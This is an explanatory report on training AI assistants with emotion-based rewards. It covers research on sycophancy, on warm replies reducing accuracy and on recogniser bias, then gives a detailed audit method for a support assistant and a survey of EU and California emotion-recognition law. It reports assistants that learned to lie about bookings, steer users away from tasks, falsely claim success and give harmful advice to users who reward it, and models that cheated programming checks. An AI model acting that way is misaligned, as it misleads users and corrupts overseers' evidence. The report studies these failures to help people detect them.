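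Adding safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking conversations the assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, which is harder to notice. Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change, and they showed none when only 2% of users rewarded harmful behaviour. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their trained Qwen models scored about the same as the original on a standard sycophancy test.

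Williams and colleagues used simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, so their results show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users give it. The finding about the 2% is still worrying, because an assistant could learn the behaviour from only a few such users.

### Warmth and accuracy

Emotion rewards seem likely to make assistants warmer, since warm replies tend to please people. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how warmth affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewrites.

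The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, from original rates of 4% to 35%. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

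Training in general doesn't seem to be the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. But the warm and cold replies may have differed in more than warmth, and the researchers checked only 50 of the warm rewrites against the original replies.

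The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and, except for the smallest model, general knowledge. A model can therefore keep its ability to solve problems and still become less likely to correct a sad user, which makes it less reassuring that *RLVER* left its model's mathematics score almost unchanged.

But the models in this experiment learned by imitating warm replies, not from an emotion reward. A model trained on users' reactions could in principle learn to be both warm and accurate if users reacted badly to mistakes. Users often can't spot a mistake straight away, though, so an emotion reward alone probably wouldn't prevent the loss of accuracy. A direct test would train a model on an emotion reward and compare the accuracy of its factual answers to sad users before and after training.

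### Errors that an assistant could inherit

Some of the expected effects have appeared in trained models, mostly with simulated users. Others are inferences from how recognisers or observers behave.

| Source of the error | Expected behaviour | Shown in a trained assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| Random misreadings | Slower learning | Inferred from models trained with automatic graders (Rad and colleagues, Egashira and colleagues) |
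| Observers label polite thanks as gratitude | More replies that prompt a "thank you", whether or not they help | Inferred |
| Recognisers miss mild annoyance and relief | Small faults persist, and fixing them earns little | Inferred |
| Raters label a frown of concentration as anger | Avoiding difficult explanations | Inferred |
| A recogniser finds false anger in one dialect | Slower learning from its speakers, whose preferences count for less | Inferred from the error rates that Dorn and colleagues measured |
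| People respond warmly to kindness even in a poor conversation | Pleasant but repetitive replies | Shown in small chatbots that real people rated (Jaques and colleagues) |
| Some users privately want validation | Endorsing everyone more readily, including people who ask for honesty | Shown with simulated users (Zhang and colleagues) |
| A few users reward harmful encouragement, and the assistant can identify them | Harmful advice for those users only | Shown with simulated users and ratings, not emotion labels (Williams and colleagues) |
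| Users can't see that a task has failed | False claims of success, or steering users away from the task | Shown with simulated users and ratings, not emotion labels (Williams and colleagues) |
| Users prefer a warm tone | More factual errors, especially for sad users | Shown for training on warm replies (Ibrahim and colleagues), inferred for emotion rewards |

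## How to audit emotion labels before and after training

A team can find many of these errors before training, and some of the tests need only a few dozen messages. Suppose an internet provider wants its text-based support assistant to leave customers less frustrated. After each reply, a recogniser scores the frustration in the customer's next message from 0 to 1, and the reply's reward is 1 minus that score.

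### Deciding what the score should measure

The team should first write down whether it wants customers to feel less frustrated, to be more satisfied with the help, or to benefit more from it. These goals can conflict within one conversation. If no engineer can come for three days, telling the customer so will frustrate them, while promising a visit tonight will satisfy them until the engineer fails to arrive.

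Each target needs its own reference. The best available reference for felt frustration and satisfaction is what the customer says when asked, despite its errors. The reference for benefit is evidence such as whether the connection works the next day. This provider mainly wants working connections, so it has to test both whether the score tracks felt frustration and whether felt frustration tracks broken connections.

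### Asking customers during the conversation

The team can ask a random 5% of customers to rate their frustration from 0 to 4 right after they send a message. Asking beforehand could change what they write. The question may also affect their later messages, so the audit should leave those out.

Some frustrated customers will close the chat without answering. The team can still run the recogniser on their last messages and compare the scores with those of customers who answered. A large difference suggests that the sample is missing many of the people the audit is about.

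Overall accuracy doesn't show how many cases of an emotion the recogniser misses or how often its flags are wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 customers say they are frustrated, and the recogniser flags 100 customers as frustrated, 60 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 82%, but a program that never flagged anyone would reach 80%. The recogniser misses 70% of the frustrated customers, and 40% of its flags are wrong. The team should report these figures for every emotion that affects the reward, because a good result for gratitude can hide a bad one for relief.

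The team should ask some customers the question twice in one conversation to check whether the score rises and falls with each customer's frustration.

### Correcting for unreliable measures

Suppose the scores correlate 0.30 with the customers' answers. Random error in both measures makes this figure lower than the true correlation, and the team can correct for it if it knows how reliable each measure is. For the answers, it can ask two differently worded questions about frustration and see how well they agree. For the recogniser, people can reword messages without changing their meaning, and the team can compare the scores for the two versions. Running the recogniser twice on the same message won't help, because it will usually give the same score.

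If the reliability is 0.6 for the recogniser and 0.7 for the answers, then

corrected correlation = 0.30 / √(0.6 × 0.7) = 0.46

The team would expect this correlation if neither measure had any random error, assuming the two measures' errors are unrelated. Unreliable measurement therefore explains part of the weak result, but even perfectly reliable versions of these measures would share only about 21% of their variation.

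Training uses the recogniser's scores, errors included, so 0.46 overstates how closely the reward follows what customers feel. Correcting only for the errors in the customers' answers gives a better estimate of 0.30 / √0.7, or 0.36.

The correction is also easy to abuse, because lower reliabilities produce a higher corrected correlation. Reliabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 would give a corrected correlation of 1.22, which is impossible. The team should publish the uncorrected correlation and both reliabilities next to any corrected one.

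### Checking that frustration isn't just negativity or swearing

Frustrated customers are often in a bad mood generally, and some swear. Labels from a recogniser that detected only bad moods or swearing would therefore still correlate with reported frustration.

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed the same problem in psychological testing. They argued that a measure should agree with other measures of the same trait (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different traits (discriminant validity). Testing both takes at least two traits and two methods, because every score reflects both the trait and the method.

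The way a trait is measured can affect the scores more than the trait itself does. In data from 1934 that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. But their ratings of honesty had a correlation of only 0.12 with a word-association test of honesty. The classmates were probably reporting a general impression of each child, a bias known as the halo effect.

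The methods should also be as different as possible. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Two language models that read the same message are similar methods, so their agreement is mainly evidence of reliability.

For the support assistant, the team could measure three traits (frustration, general bad mood and coarse language) by two methods (the customers' answers and the recogniser's scores). The multitrait-multimethod matrix below uses invented correlations from 1,000 messages. Reliabilities are in brackets, and correlations between the two measures of the same trait in bold.

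| | Customer: frustration | Customer: bad mood | Customer: coarse language | Recogniser: frustration | Recogniser: bad mood | Recogniser: coarse language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: frustration | (0.70) | | | | | |
| Customer: bad mood | 0.40 | (0.75) | | | | |
| Customer: coarse language | 0.15 | 0.10 | (0.80) | | | |
| Recogniser: frustration | **0.30** | 0.28 | 0.45 | (0.60) | | |
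| Recogniser: bad mood | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.20 | 0.58 | (0.65) | |
| Recogniser: coarse language | 0.12 | 0.08 | **0.60** | 0.50 | 0.40 | (0.90) |

Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. The bold correlations should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. All three are.
2. Each bold correlation should be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by different methods in its row and column. Frustration fails, because the recogniser's frustration score correlates 0.30 with reported frustration but 0.45 with how coarse customers say their language was.
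3. Each bold correlation should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Frustration fails again, because the recogniser's scores for frustration and bad mood correlate 0.58. That is almost as high as the reliability of the frustration score, so the recogniser barely distinguishes between the two.
4. The traits should be related in the same pattern whichever method measures them. Here, customers' frustration goes mostly with bad mood and hardly at all with coarse language, but the recogniser's frustration score is closely tied to both.

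Many respectable psychological tests fail the third criterion, so a label that fails it may still be usable. But a label must at least meet the second. This score clearly fails the second criterion and is better described as a measure of coarse language, so rewarding the assistant for a low score would mostly reward it for having customers who don't swear.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, keep these criteria but point out that the original version uses raw correlations, which mix real relations with measurement error, and has no formal significance tests. Their update measures each trait with several questions, corrects for error before building the matrix, and tests each criterion statistically. Customers in the middle of a support chat may not finish the longer questionnaire this requires, so the team could spread the questions across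 customers.

### Comparing false positive rates between groups

To compare groups, the team needs messages from customers who weren't frustrated, as judged by the customers themselves or by readers from the same group. The team should get information about dialect or background only from customers who choose to state it.

The number of messages needed depends on the size of the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

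n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two false positive rates. For a gap like the one Dorn and colleagues found for anger, 25% against 60%, this gives 7.85 × 0.4275 / 0.1225, or about 28 messages per group. For 25% against 30%, it gives 7.85 × 0.3975 / 0.0025, or about 1,250.

An audit of 56 calm messages would probably reveal a very large gap, so a developer has little excuse for missing one. But a small audit that finds no gap can't rule out one of 5 points, because a rate of 25% measured on 28 messages could easily be 16 points too high or too low.

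These figures assume that each message comes from a different person. If 20% of messages are frustrated, the team has to collect about 1,560 per group to get 1,250 calm ones. To compare how much frustration the recogniser misses, the team would have to collect 6,250 per group to get 1,250 frustrated ones.

### Pairs of messages with the same meaning

Groups may write about different problems, which can affect the error rates measured for each group. The team can control for this by testing pairs of messages that vary only in dialect or politeness. A dialect pair might be "it always crashes when I log in" and "it be crashing when I log in". A politeness pair might be "still getting the error" and "sorry to bother you again, but I'm still getting the error".

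People who speak the dialect should write the pairs, and other speakers should confirm that both versions express the same amount of frustration. The team then drops any pair those speakers disagree about. This check matters most for pairs that differ in politeness, because an apology can change what a message conveys.

The test uses only pairs whose two versions get different labels, because the other pairs provide no evidence about bias. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the recogniser flags only the dialect version in 30 and only the standard version in 8. Without bias, the 38 pairs should split roughly evenly, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tests.

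These pairs can reveal errors that come from the writing itself, which Herbert and colleagues' swaps of "he" and "she" can't. The pairs can't show how often customers write such sentences, so the team also needs the comparison of real messages.

### Testing whether flattery raises the reward

Before training on the reward, the team should also test it on replies of equal quality. For questions with a known solution, it can write two versions of each reply, one with only the solution and one that adds a compliment such as "great question, you clearly know your way around a router". Each customer then gets one version at random, and the recogniser labels their next messages as usual.

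Agreement is harder to vary, because agreeing with a customer who is wrong makes the reply worse. The team can avoid this problem by using choices with no wrong answer. If two data plans cost the same and suit the customer equally well, the assistant can recommend either the plan the customer already prefers or the other one.

In both tests, the average reward should stay the same. If it changes, the team can compare the difference with the effect of solving the problem. Suppose a compliment raises the reward by 0.05, and a working solution raises it by 0.20 compared with a failed one. The compliment then adds a quarter as much reward as the solution and is much easier to produce. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a rise of 0.05 takes about 565 customers for each version.

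If the training will use simulated customers, they need the same test. The test is easier to run with them because one simulated customer can react to both versions.

### Sending highly rewarded replies to a stronger check

The reward can rise while the replies get worse, so the team needs a stronger check on some of the replies during training. For example, an experienced support agent could read the conversation and look up whether the fault was real and the advice correct. Checking a random sample of highly rewarded replies shows whether the share of bad ones is growing. If 2% of highly rewarded replies contain a new kind of error, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one. A smaller sample of poorly rewarded replies can also reveal honest answers that customers disliked.

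The results of these checks can also be used in training. In *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang (2026) fine-tuned a language model on arithmetic using an exploitable reward model. Training on that reward alone cut accuracy from 82% to 32%. Correcting the reward with a reliable check on 5% of the replies raised accuracy to 98%, the same as checking every reply.

Choosing which replies to check can make a limited number of checks more useful. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with programming problems, using a small model that wrote 16 answers to each. The first check ran tests that the model could replace with its own. The second, which required more resources, ran the real tests. About a quarter of the answers involved cheating when the experiment began, and the second check could be run on only a third of the answers that passed the first.

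As in LUSTER, each answer's reward depends on the others in its set. A cheat that is the only one of 16 answers to pass stands out and gets a relative reward of 3.75, while each of 15 passing answers gets 0.25. Li and colleagues therefore started with the sets in which the fewest answers had passed. They also gave caught cheats a penalty instead of an ordinary failing mark. If b is the reward for failing and a the reward for passing, a caught cheat got

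2b − a

With rewards of 0.5 for failing and 3.5 for passing, a cheating answer gets −2.5, which is as far below failing as passing is above it. If the only passing answers in a set are cheats, marking them as failures makes every reward equal, so the model learns nothing from that set. The penalty gives cheats a lower reward than failures, which pushes the model away from cheating.

Cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When Li and colleagues checked random sets of answers with the same penalty, 36% to 52% of answers still involved cheating late in training. Without the penalty, choosing the sets with the fewest passes was no better than choosing at random.

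For the support assistant, this suggests looking first at cases where only one of several replies to the same message left the customer calm. That reply may be the one promising an engineer tonight. But frustration scores aren't simply pass or fail. Li and colleagues also assume that the stronger check is reliable, so if a support agent misjudges a good reply, their rule gives that reply the lowest reward. A milder penalty may be safer where the checkers often disagree.

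### Testing the assistant on customers who are wrong

After training, the team should test the assistant separately on customers who are right and customers who are wrong. Billing disputes are useful because the provider can check the bill. Suppose training raises the assistant's rate of agreement from 80% to 88% with customers who are right, and from 15% to 30% with customers who are wrong. If the test contains equal numbers of both, overall accuracy falls only from 82.5% to 79%, but the assistant wrongly agrees with twice as many customers.

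Every test should also have a version in which the customer adds "if I'm wrong about this, just tell me". If wrongful agreement rises just as much in that version, the problem isn't that the assistant is guessing what customers want to hear without instructions, so telling it to be honest probably won't fix it. The team should write these tests for its own product, because standard sycophancy tests missed such changes in experiments by Zhang and colleagues and by Williams and colleagues.

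Some harm appears only later, so the provider can assign customers at random to the old or the new assistant and count how many get in touch again about the same fault within two weeks. If frustration scores fall but repeat contacts rise, the assistant has learned to calm people without helping them. Detecting a small rise in repeat contacts, such as from 20% to 22%, takes about 6,500 customers per assistant. A large provider can reach that number quickly, but a start-up may not.

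### Why warmth and empathy scores are not enough

Having people rate the assistant's warmth or empathy may not catch these problems, because the ratings can go up when an assistant becomes more sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, had people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate the chatbot. Perceived empathy correlated with sycophancy at 0.32 in one sample and 0.24 in another.

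The scale has eight statements, which raters score from 1 to 5 without needing a correct answer to compare the chatbot's replies with. Rehani and colleagues developed it with 877 people in three studies and found that the statements form three groups: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's view without disagreeing or questioning assumptions), obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm about the conversation).

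| Part of the scale | Correlation with perceived empathy (two samples) | Correlation with trust (two samples) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 |
| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 |

The scale is useful for an audit mainly because its parts are separate. People trusted obsequious chatbots less, so ordinary ratings might well reveal crude flattery. But uncritical agreement was associated with higher empathy ratings and made no difference to trust. A team that relied on trust and empathy ratings could remove the flattery, leave the uncritical agreement, and conclude that the assistant had improved.

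Language models can apply the scale cheaply, though they seem to exaggerate the differences between conversations. Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate 838 conversations in which the chatbot had been told either to flatter and agree with the user or to challenge them. All three models told the two kinds apart on every part of the scale. But GPT-4's ratings showed a gap of 2.2 points in excitement, while ratings by people, who scored only a small selection of the conversations, showed a gap of about 0.4. GPT-4 also gave the flattering chatbots nearly the same average on all three parts, between 4.8 and 5.0. This looks like a halo effect, so the team should have people rate a sample before relying on a model's scores for the separate parts.

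The scale has other limits. The raters were reading someone else's conversation, and flattery may be harder to notice when it is aimed at you. The chatbots had instructions to be sycophantic or not, which probably made them differ more than an emotion reward would. The scale also can't show whether agreement was deserved, because a chatbot that supports a customer who is right still gets a high score. The team should therefore use it on the billing disputes and compare scores for customers who were right with scores for those who were wrong.

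### Findings that should stop the use of a label

The team should decide what would count as failure before it sees any results. For example, it could decide that a compliment may be worth at most a tenth of a working solution. The exact limits are a matter of judgement, but each of these findings is a good reason to change course:

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| The score follows coarse language or general mood more closely than reported frustration | Don't use it as a reward, and rename it if it stays in use for monitoring |
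| The false positive rate is clearly higher for one group | Don't use it as a reward or to filter conversations, and report monitoring figures for each group separately |
| Flattery or agreement raises the reward by more than the limit | Don't train on the score |
| The stronger check finds a growing share of bad replies among the highly rewarded ones | Pause training |
| The trained assistant agrees with more customers who are wrong, or repeat contacts rise | Return to the earlier version |

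A label that fails as a reward may still be good enough for monitoring, but its errors can change between releases. If a new version of the assistant writes more formally, customers may swear less, and the frustration score would fall even if they were just as frustrated. The team should collect a fresh sample of self-reports with each major release, and stop using the score for monitoring if its relation to the self-reports has changed.

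### Consent and the law

Before any of this, the provider should tell customers that software will score their messages for emotion and that the scores may help train the assistant. Customers should be able to refuse and still get support. Answers about dialect or background need separate permission.

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education. According to the law firm Wiggin, the only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons, so an employee's consent doesn't make such a system lawful. Biometric Update reports that the European Commission's guidelines treat detecting a smile as outside the ban, but treat concluding from it that the person is happy as emotion recognition. Psychologists dispute that inference from expression to feeling.

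Under the guidelines, a call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' emotions, according to the law firm CMS. It also doesn't cover inferring emotions from written text without biometric data. The provider's text-based assistant is therefore outside the ban, but a voice assistant that scored the emotions of the provider's own staff would probably fall within it. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, also lists systems that monitor students' attention, which is relevant to developers of tutoring assistants.

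The ban has applied since February 2025. Emotion recognition that the Act permits can still count as high-risk, but the European Union has postponed the duties for such systems. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of those duties to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. A system that the AI Act allows may still be unlawful under EU data protection law, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out.

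California passed its own workplace ban in 2026. GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) contains the text of the law, which bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. The governor signed it on 30 September, and most such laws take effect the following 1 January. Each violation can cost an employer up to $500, and the law exempts some aviation, defence and space work under federal requirements. An analysis of an earlier version of the bill for the California Assembly described inferring emotional states as one of several "scientifically questionable" practices.

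California's law protects employees and not customers, but it appears to go further than the EU's ban in one respect. The California law's definition of a surveillance tool includes tools that collect employees' communications, with no exception for written text. An employer that scored its staff's messages to an internal helpdesk assistant for frustration could therefore break California's law even if the EU's ban didn't cover the system.
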